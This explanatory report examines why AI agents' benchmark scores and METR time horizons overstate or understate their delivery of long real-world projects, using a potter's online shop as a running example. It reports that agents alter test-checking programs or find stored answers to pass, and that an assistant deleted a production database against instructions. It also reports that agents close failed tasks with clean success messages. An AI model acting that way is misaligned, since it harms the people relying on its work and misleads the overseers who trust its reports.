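# The gap between what AI systems can do and the long real-world projects they complete

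## What separates being able to do a task from finishing a project?

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Businesses use agents to write code, answer customers and update records. Researchers measure agents mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a standard way of scoring, and scores have risen fast. A project is larger than a benchmark task. It runs for days or months, depends on accounts, money and other people, and is finished only when the person who ordered it accepts the result. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the field with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the mismatch between test results and real use. An agent with a high score may still fail at a real project. A low score may also reflect a lack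 of budget or a working connection rather than a lack of skill.

### Model, scaffold and elicitation

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text or images and produces text. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model writes the next command. Two agents with the same model can therefore perform very differently. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) compared seven scaffolds on a single software task. Under a scaffold called Tau, an open model with 27 billion parameters finished the task using 17,416 tokens, the fragments of text that providers count to measure use. Under Codex, OpenAI's coding scaffold, with an extra tool server attached, the same model finished using 2,418,828 tokens, 139 times as many. A tester who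 stopped the Codex run at a million tokens would have recorded a failure, even though the model could do the task.

Elicitation is the effort that testers put into prompts, tools and budget to get the best performance from a model. It costs money and complicates comparisons. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tested several scaffold changes on Codex, including one that had the agent stop and report a difficulty before continuing. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive puzzle games, the variants with higher mean scores also had higher mean costs. Extra computation may explain part of the gain, but the higher scores could also have raised the costs, because an agent that gets further in a game plays more of it. A better retry rule or planning routine improves an agent, but *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that this does not by itself show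 that the underlying model has become more capable.

### Capability and realised execution

Capability is what a system can achieve at its best, given enough attempts, enough budget and help with obstacles unrelated to the skill being tested. Such obstacles include CAPTCHAs (puzzles that keep automated programs off websites), rate limits and crashed servers. One well-documented success is enough to establish a capability. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) defend this generous standard, arguing that what works only under favourable conditions today may soon become common, and that institutions need the warning. They also grant that a single unlikely success is weak evidence about the next attempt.

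Realised execution is the share of started projects that an agent delivers and the client accepts, on time and within budget, without avoidable human help. The denominator includes projects that were abandoned, arrived late, or needed a person to rescue them. Help is avoidable when a shortcoming of the agent made it necessary. For example, help counts against the agent if it loses track of a price list it already has and asks for it again, but not if a bank requires a human signature.

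### Opening a small online shop

Suppose a potter wants to sell forty kinds of mug and bowl online. She asks an agent to open the shop by 1 November for at most €500, which involves building the site, writing the product pages, connecting a payment service, setting delivery charges, publishing a returns policy and answering the first customers. Suppose also that the agent has done each of these tasks at least once in tests, so we know it can do them. She will have a working shop only if four further conditions hold: the agent succeeds reliably, its work meets her standard, it has the access and resources it needs, and other people act in time.

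An agent that can issue one refund correctly needs reliability to keep doing so for a month. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, draw on aviation and nuclear engineering to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For the potter, consistency means that the same request gets the same treatment on Monday and on Thursday. Robustness means that the agent copes when the payment service times out or a customer words the request oddly. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence matches its results, so that she can tell which cases to check. Safety, in their narrow sense, means that failures stay small, such as a misspelt product name rather than a deleted order history. They cite an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions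 not to. Across 15 models, they found that reliability had improved far less than accuracy over two years of releases. The study first appeared in February 2026 and so leaves out the newest models, but its warning about method still applies, because a higher average score does not necessarily mean steadier behaviour.

An agent can also finish a job by its own account without meeting the potter's standard. The pages load and the test payment goes through, but the photographs cut off the handles and the returns policy gives customers 14 days where she wanted 30. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 507 simulated business tasks, 98 of them in retail, and records a similar failure. A customer complained about a stand mixer that had been stuck in transit for two weeks. The agent found the order, looked up the policy and opened a ticket. No tool crashed,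 but the agent marked the ticket as solved when the shop's rules required it to stay on hold until the carrier had answered. Such failures are common. Among 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 81% ended with a clean closing message after the agent had used a tool that changes records, so a potter who read only the closing messages would mistake most of these failures for finished work.

Finishing a project also takes access and resources, which depend only partly on the agent's skill. The payment service requires proof of identity, a bank account and a code from the potter's phone. The web host's sign-up page has a CAPTCHA. Someone still has to photograph the new bowls, which an agent without hands or a camera cannot do. The €500 has to cover both hosting and the agent's running costs, and a scaffold poorly matched to the model can use it up on work the model could have done cheaply.

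Finishing a project also depends on other people. The payment company takes six working days to check the potter's documents. She is at a craft fair over the weekend and doesn't approve the returns policy until Tuesday. Nobody at the courier's sales desk replies. Because of these delays, an agent that writes forty product pages in an hour would still miss the 1 November deadline, and writing them in a minute wouldn't make the project any less late.

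Doing well on one condition does not make up for failing another. For example, a business can't sell anything through an attractive site without an approved payment account. The chance of meeting all four conditions is therefore no higher than the chance of meeting the least likely one.

### One success in five, or five out of five

The choice of measure can change the answer even where the agent, the task and the budget stay the same. Let p be the probability that an agent succeeds on one attempt at a task, and let the attempts be independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1−p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

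1−(1−p)^k.

Researchers call this quantity pass@k. The probability that all k attempts succeed is

p^k,

which they write as pass^k. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, traces pass@k to a 2021 paper on code generation and pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of conversations with customers.

Suppose the agent handles a certain kind of refund correctly half the time (p = 0.5). Over five refunds (k = 5), it gets at least one right with probability 1−0.5^5, about 97%, and all five right with probability 0.5^5, about 3%. Both figures describe the same agent, so a developer could accurately advertise the 97% while a customer complains about the 3%. For a 90% chance of five correct refunds in a row, p would have to be about 0.98.

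Pass@k is the natural measure of capability, and for some work it is also a practical one. A programmer with good automatic tests can let an agent try ten times and keep the version that passes. The potter has no such test for refunds, and every attempt involves a real customer's money. Li and colleagues restored the database to its starting state before each attempt, as a fair experiment requires, but in a shop the wrong refund has already left the account before the next attempt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated tries by the current system, and neither predicts nor bounds what further training could achieve. Even for the current system, twenty failures out of twenty do not prove that p is zero.

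Both formulas apply to a single task. A benchmark average combines tasks with different values of p, so putting it into the formulas gives badly wrong answers. Li and colleagues ran every model twenty times on each of their 507 tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and for Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

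| Model | Success per attempt | Tasks with at least one success in 20 | Tasks with 20 successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79%) | 241 (48%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71%) | 231 (46%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (94%) | 68 (13%) |

(For twenty out of twenty, Li and colleagues report an estimate that raises each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power. It comes out a little higher for two of the models, at 47% for GPT-6 Astra and 18% for Kimi-K3.)

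In twenty attempts at each task, GPT-6 Astra always solved 231 tasks, never solved 147, and had mixed results on only 129. If every task had the same p of 0.583, it would almost certainly solve each one at least once, and the probability of solving a given task all twenty times would be about one in 50,000. Kimi-K3 has nearly the same average, but it had mixed results on 408 tasks. With an agent like GPT-6 Astra, the potter could learn in a trial week which jobs to keep for herself, and a second attempt would seldom help. With one like Kimi-K3, another attempt often would help if somebody could recognise the good one, but she could leave very few jobs unwatched.

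### Why benchmarks err in both directions

Benchmarks whose tasks are tidier than real work overstate what an agent will deliver. Li and colleagues also gave eight of the models they tested HumanEval+, a set of 164 short programming exercises with exact instructions and automatic tests. All eight scored between 91% and 95%. On the business tasks, where an agent has to question a simulated customer, follow a policy and change the right records, they scored between 19% and 66.5%. OpenAI's o3-pro trailed the company's newer GPT-5.4 by 3 points on the exercises and by 46 on the business tasks.

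Training on similar tasks also inflates benchmark scores. The simplest case is data contamination, in which benchmark questions end up in the training data. This can also happen without a leak, because, as Kapoor and colleagues observe, anyone who can specify a task precisely enough to grade it automatically can also train a model on tasks just like it. Li and colleagues openly did something close to this when they trained Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with rewards from their own sandbox. Its score on the business tasks rose from 52% to 61%, level with or slightly above GPT-6 Astra. The gain may be real, but we can't tell from the score alone how much of it would carry over to a real retailer with different software and rules.

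Low budgets, by contrast, make benchmarks understate what agents can do. Kapoor and colleagues mention an Anthropic experiment in which agents wrote a C compiler at a cost of about $20,000. Benchmark developers can't afford hundreds of tasks at that price, so they keep tasks short and spending modest, and their results don't show what an agent could do with a larger budget. Incidental obstacles lower scores too. A CAPTCHA or a rate limit can end a run that was going well, and nobody is there to clear it when a test has thousands of runs. Li and colleagues, for instance, counted system errors and failed connections to the model as unsuccessful attempts, which is sensible for measuring reliability but harsh for measuring skill.

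There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and the gap between capability and realised execution has no fixed size. Even the narrower gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was 25 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 80 for Kimi-K3 on the same 507 tasks. For GPT-5.4 it was 9 points over five attempts at the programming exercises and 66 over twenty attempts at the business tasks. A larger budget can turn a failed run into a completed one, as the million-token cut-off would have shown for the 27-billion-parameter model. The help allowed matters just as much. An agent published an iPhone app for Kapoor and colleagues with one avoidable intervention, so the app counts as evidence of capability but not towards realised execution. Any figure for the gap therefore has to be reported with the task, the budget and the rules about help. So does any time horizon, which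 is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

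## How long a task can AI systems finish on their own?

The best-known time horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about thirty people in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and the major AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. METR wanted a scale that would outlast any single benchmark. Models soon reach the top score on a benchmark, and scores on its harder successor can't be compared with the old ones, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes. Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts easy and hard ones on the same scale.

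### From human hours to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, with some in cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. The shortest are 66 single-step software tasks that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The longest include machine-learning problems on which most experts make some progress in eight hours. Most of the tasks in between come from HCAST, METR's own set of software tasks.

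People with relevant expertise first did the tasks while being timed, and METR used the average time of the successful attempts as each task's length. METR then ran each model on the same tasks inside a scaffold and recorded how often it succeeded. The human times predicted the models' success rates well. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain summary of the study, reports that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost always on tasks that took people under four minutes, and less than a tenth of the time on tasks that took more than about four hours.

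For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t))).

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and the fit supplies the other two numbers. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how sharply success falls with length. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one minute to two counts as the same step as going from one hour to two. Setting the probability to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

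h₈₀ = h · 4^(−1/β).

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These values imply a β of about 0.58, a gentle slope. On this curve, the model would succeed at about 72% of one-hour tasks and about 40% of ten-hour tasks. A gentle slope also makes the horizon sensitive to small changes in success rates. If success on tasks at the 50% horizon rose from 50% to 65%, and the rest of the curve moved with it, that horizon would nearly triple.

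### From half a minute to a working week

METR plots each model's horizon on a logarithmic scale against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled about every seven months across models released from 2019 to early 2025. The latest of these models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour.

In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives new estimates for 14 of the 33 models measured until then. Most fell within the old confidence intervals, and the estimate for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole series, but every 89 days for models released since 2024. A correction to the modelling in March 2026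 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

The table follows the series to late 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the values up to Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the value for Claude Mythos Preview. The last row comes from press coverage of METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

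| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours (interval 5 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

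By the spring of 2026, METR's task suite was nearly too easy to measure the models' time horizons. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones available, which is why its interval is very wide. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee. For Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound and warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had.

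The November report uses a larger suite, with more open-ended tasks and others that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the technology newspaper The Information for the main results, which are that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These two figures fit the earlier series, since a horizon of twelve hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months, would have reached about 46 hours by September.

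It is less clear whether progress is still speeding up. Both articles compare the new rate with a doubling time of about four months, which they attribute to METR's original chart, but the original figure, from March 2025, was seven months. January's estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, shorter than the new estimate of 3.6 months (about 110 days). Because the suites differ, this doesn't show a slowdown either. Horizons have probably doubled every three to four months since 2024, about twice as fast as in the longer record.

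### How far to trust the number of hours

The growth rate is better established than any single time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, examined METR's figures for how long each task takes people. METR treats these times as exact, but they may come from only a few attempts, they exclude failed attempts, and they are rough estimates where nobody succeeded. Allowing for this uncertainty widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, because a task that defeats some skilled people is harder than it appears from the successful attempts alone. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

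If METR's testers all took twice as long as they should have, every time horizon would be double its true length, but the growth rate would be the same. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers, and he may be right. Naam notes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the times describe generally skilled programmers, while a specialist in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Neither problem affects the growth rate unless the bias changes with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler suggests one bias that might, and asks METR for the data to test it. If stronger people did the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

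Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Plotted against the logarithm of human time, difficulty rose in nearly a straight line over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

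This makes recent progress look more impressive. Going from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes took 21 months, and most of that increase was within the flat stretch. The next increase, to about six hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, was ninefold and outside the flat stretch, and it took about twelve months.

### When the agent cheats

A horizon also depends on what counts as a success. METR's original tasks are all scored automatically, and an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work, for example by finding stored answers or altering the program that checks them. How METR treats such runs can affect the horizon more than anything in the previous section.

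In June 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. It got the lowest value by counting cheating as failure and the highest by counting it as success. The middle value is about what we'd expect if those runs were left out. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, which equals about sixteen months of progress if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

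None of these treatments measures what the model could have done honestly. Counting every cheat as a failure understates its capability if it took short cuts on tasks it could have solved. Leaving those runs out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. The 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheats as failures, is the most relevant of the three to someone commissioning a project, because software that passes its tests by altering them is not what the client asked for. That estimate may still be too low as a measure of skill.

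### Messy tasks

Tasks that a program can score also tend to be simpler in other ways. Kwa and colleagues list five systematic differences between their tasks and real ones, and Witkin uses these in his case against the chart. A program does all the scoring, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with other agents. Resources are rarely scarce, a single mistake rarely has serious consequences, and the environment doesn't change unless the agent acts on it. The potter's online shop differs in all five ways. For example, the agent needs the courier to reply, the budget is €500, a mistaken refund is hard to reverse, and customers keep ordering while the agent works.

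To find out how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", giving a task one point for each of 16 features it had. The features include whether the agent can do something irreversible and whether the task is hard to restart. Others concern working conditions, such as limited resources, changing circumstances, and real-time coordination with others. The list also covers whether the instructions leave the scoring unclear, whether the agent can check its own work, and whether it must look for information that nobody gave it. Two contractors and one researcher assigned the labels.

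Models did worse on messier tasks, partly because those tasks tend to be long. The suite has very few tasks that are both short and messy. But models also succeeded less often on messier tasks than length alone would predict. They improved over time at a similar rate on the more and less messy tasks, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

That is some evidence against the idea that progress is confined to tidy problems, but it covers only a small part of the range of messiness. No task in the suite scored above 8 out of 16, while Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. The ratings also make messiness look more damaging than it is in general, because the raters used a list of features chosen because they seemed to trouble the models of the time. The ratings may therefore predict little about the models of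 late 2026, which may have different weaknesses.

### Designing an evaluation and judging an argument

The November report moves further from tidy tasks by including work that calls for judgement. Companies train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. This works best when a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may have sped up less on skills whose results are harder to check. Choosing a research direction is one such skill, since it can take months to learn whether the choice was good.

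METR tested AI models on two judgement tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people given the same task. According to press reports, METR thinks some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

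The evaluation-design result suggests that a task's length alone doesn't determine whether a model can do it. A researcher might well spend a week designing a good evaluation. If only length mattered, a model with a horizon of a working week should produce something useful about half the time, but the models produced nothing useful. However, the score depends on the standard METR's staff applied. They know what a useful evaluation looks like, but they were judging proposals for their own line of work, and they may reject most ideas from human colleagues too. The philosophy task avoids this problem by comparing models with people, but scoring an argument is a narrower skill than deciding which research to pursue.

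Two tasks are too few to show how large the shortfall is across all work that needs judgement, or how fast it is shrinking. Sayash Kapoor, whose work on open-world evaluations takes a similar direction, welcomed METR's move to more creative tests. He wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks and thinks a fuller understanding will take much more work.

### What a horizon of a week does not mean

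A time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent spends working on it. An agent may take twenty minutes to finish a task that takes a programmer a day, or run all night on one that takes the programmer an hour. The measure also excludes time spent waiting for others, such as the potter's payment company.

The time horizon also leaves out cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains a separate measure that METR proposed in July 2026, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. METR tried the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models started from an already highly tuned record,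 with up to $10,000 for each run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 achieved none once METR had checked their results, so GPT-5 was not worth paying for on this task despite its time horizon of three hours.

An agent fails half the time on tasks as long as its 50% horizon, so it can't be trusted with jobs of that length. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% bar doesn't measure reliable performance, and horizons at higher success rates are much shorter. Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, according to Naam. METR's formula would give Opus 4.5 a 95% horizon of around two minutes, though the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found makes extrapolating that far down the curve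 doubtful.

The curve also doesn't show whether a model with a 50% success rate on week-long tasks has an even chance of completing each one or always completes the same half. Kimi-K3 and GPT-6 Astra differed in a similar way on Li and colleagues' business tasks.

Time horizons also differ by kind of work. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (October 2026) that its agents completed 46% of real in-house research tasks of two to four hours, which is far short of a working week. On one set of freelance projects, the success rate does not fall as projects get longer. It does fall with length on METR's own tasks, and Ord (2025) suggests in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human would explain much of the decline.

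## Why does success fall as a project gets longer?

A long task has more steps than a short one, and each step is another chance to fail. If the steps are independent and a single error ruins the task, the pass^k formula also describes a chain of steps. An agent that gets each step right with probability p completes n steps with probability p^n, which falls to one half when

n = ln 0.5 / ln p.

An agent that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to explain how scores on short questions can level off while time horizons keep doubling. A gain of 0.9 percentage points barely changes the score on a benchmark of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks with ten times as many steps. Each further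 doubling in length requires halving the error rate, which adds half as many points to the score as the previous halving did.

### A constant rate of failure

Few real tasks divide into equal steps, and the constant risk per human minute that Ord proposed avoids counting them. An agent then completes a task of length t with probability

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50),

where T50 is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with T50 as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with an even chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

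The formula also gives the horizons for higher success rates. The 80% horizon is T50 multiplied by ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, and the 99% horizon is about 1/69 of T50. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 14 minutes. With the seven-month doubling time of early 2025, Ord expected the 99% horizon to reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the delay is about 22 months.

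The model predicts that the 50% horizon is 3.1 times the 80% horizon, which we can check against METR's measurements. The table's values for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord's essay, those for o3 and GPT-5 from a forum post in *tdko's shortform*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 from The Decoder. METR measured these four AI systems on its older task suite. The 80% value for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam.

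| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 |

Every ratio is above 3.1. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is partly noise, since the confidence interval for its 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the model solved a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours but about half of those that take four to sixteen. The first four 80% horizons also lie between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely changes with length, so a small change in a model's success rate changes its 80% horizon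 a lot. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is well above 30 minutes, but METR could give only a lower bound for its 50% horizon, so we can't tell whether the ratio has come back down.

Ord has since given up the constant rate. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a reanalysis of METR's data that adds one number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

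The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as a task goes on if k is below 1. Estimates of k for AI agents cluster around 0.6, which makes the 50% horizon 6.6 times the 80% horizon. This is much closer to the measured ratios than a constant rate gets. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 has a 35% chance of success, higher than the 25% a constant rate predicts. On tasks half as long as that horizon, its chance is 63%, lower than the predicted 71%.

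For the people METR timed, k is about 0.37. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of twelve hours. With a constant failure rate, their success rate at twelve hours would have been only 2^−8, or 0.4%. (Ord's 2025 essay gives 6.25%, but his formula gives the lower number, which strengthens his point.) The difference may arise because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, or because the average combines strong and weak performers.

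None of these formulas gives a dependable 99% horizon. The revised formula puts it at a twentieth of the length METR's logistic curve implies, and Ord finds that both fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### Easy tasks and impossible ones

A falling failure rate in METR's data doesn't show that agents get steadier as they work, because the data compare short tasks with different, longer ones and don't track the risk of failure from the first hour of a task to the tenth. A mixture of easy and impossible tasks would produce the same pattern. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, never succeeded at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

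Suppose that tasks twice as long came in the same mixture, and that doubling the length squared the agent's chance of success on each one. Its success rate would stay at 100% on the easy third and zero on the impossible third, but fall from 50% to 25% on the middle third, so overall success would drop from 50% to 42%. Halving the length would raise overall success only to 57%, and the agent would reach 80% only on tasks so short that hardly any were impossible for it. Ord allowed for this in 2025, noting that each task could have its own constant failure rate even if the average rate across tasks was not constant.

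Retries would help little, as with GPT-6 Astra on the business tasks. Three attempts at each task would raise the success rate on the middle third of tasks from 50% to 87.5%, but the overall rate only from 50% to 62.5%.

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LongCLI-Bench*, found that successes clustered on the same projects. They tested agents on 20 software projects that take an expert more than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) on average. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16.7% of projects per attempt. With an equal chance on every project, it would have completed 42% of them at least once in three attempts, but it completed only 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the same two projects in all three runs and no others. Retrying helps when an agent fails by chance, but not when it lacks a skill the project requires.

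### Carrying out a plan

An agent can fail because it chose a bad plan, lacked some knowledge, or made a mistake while carrying out a good plan. Sinha and colleagues isolated mistakes of the third kind by supplying the plan and the knowledge. They gave each model a list that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. With a steady accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

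Accuracy per turn fell as the runs went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it already had, so carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain the decline. To find the cause, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns. With a flawless record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so length did some harm by itself. Accuracy fell further as they planted more wrong answers in the record, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns largely by predicting how a text continues, and the most likely continuation of a record full of errors may be another error. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a clean record, but planted errors still lowered their accuracy.

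Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer kept their accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. For models that answered directly, deleting earlier turns helped, but asking them to check their own work did not fully stop earlier errors from lowering their accuracy.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add up more than about six words without it. GPT-5, using reasoning, could add up 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps.

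Newer models can do more even without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer at once. It also finds much higher scores on tasks with several sequential steps, such as chains of look-ups. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in the test suite, but it is well above the same researchers' earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

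Adding up numbers is a narrow test, and an agent that can carry out thousands of steps may still choose the wrong ones. Feng and colleagues tested this by giving agents a written plan, with no code, for each software project. With the plans, Opus 4.6 completed 58% of projects, up from 17%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex completed 42%, up from 15%. For these early 2026 models, choosing the steps was a larger obstacle than Sinha and colleagues' experiment would suggest. Execution still mattered, since Opus 4.6 failed on about four projects in ten even with a plan.

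### Lost information and late repairs

At each step, the model has only the information about earlier work that the scaffold passes to it. When the record of a long run exceeds the model's input limit, the scaffold has to shorten it, often by replacing older parts with a summary. A detail that the summary omits is lost unless the agent saved it elsewhere and later retrieves it. The potter's agent might publish a 30-day returns policy in the first week and tell a customer in the third week that she has 14 days. In the long runs Feng and colleagues examined, agents forgot constraints they had received earlier, and the agent in Kapoor and colleagues' app-publishing trial forgot credentials it needed.

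Agents also broke at least one existing feature in 12 to 30% of LongCLI-Bench runs, although on average more than 98% of the individual checks on existing features still passed. One failed check in a hundred is easy to miss, and it can be enough for a client to reject the work.

An error does more damage the longer it goes unnoticed. In most failed attempts in Li and colleagues' simulated businesses, the agent reported no problem in its closing message. Feng and colleagues saw a related failure in software, where agents blamed the code for a fault in the environment. They edited the code and left the real fault in place, so any later work that depended on the faulty part of the environment failed too.

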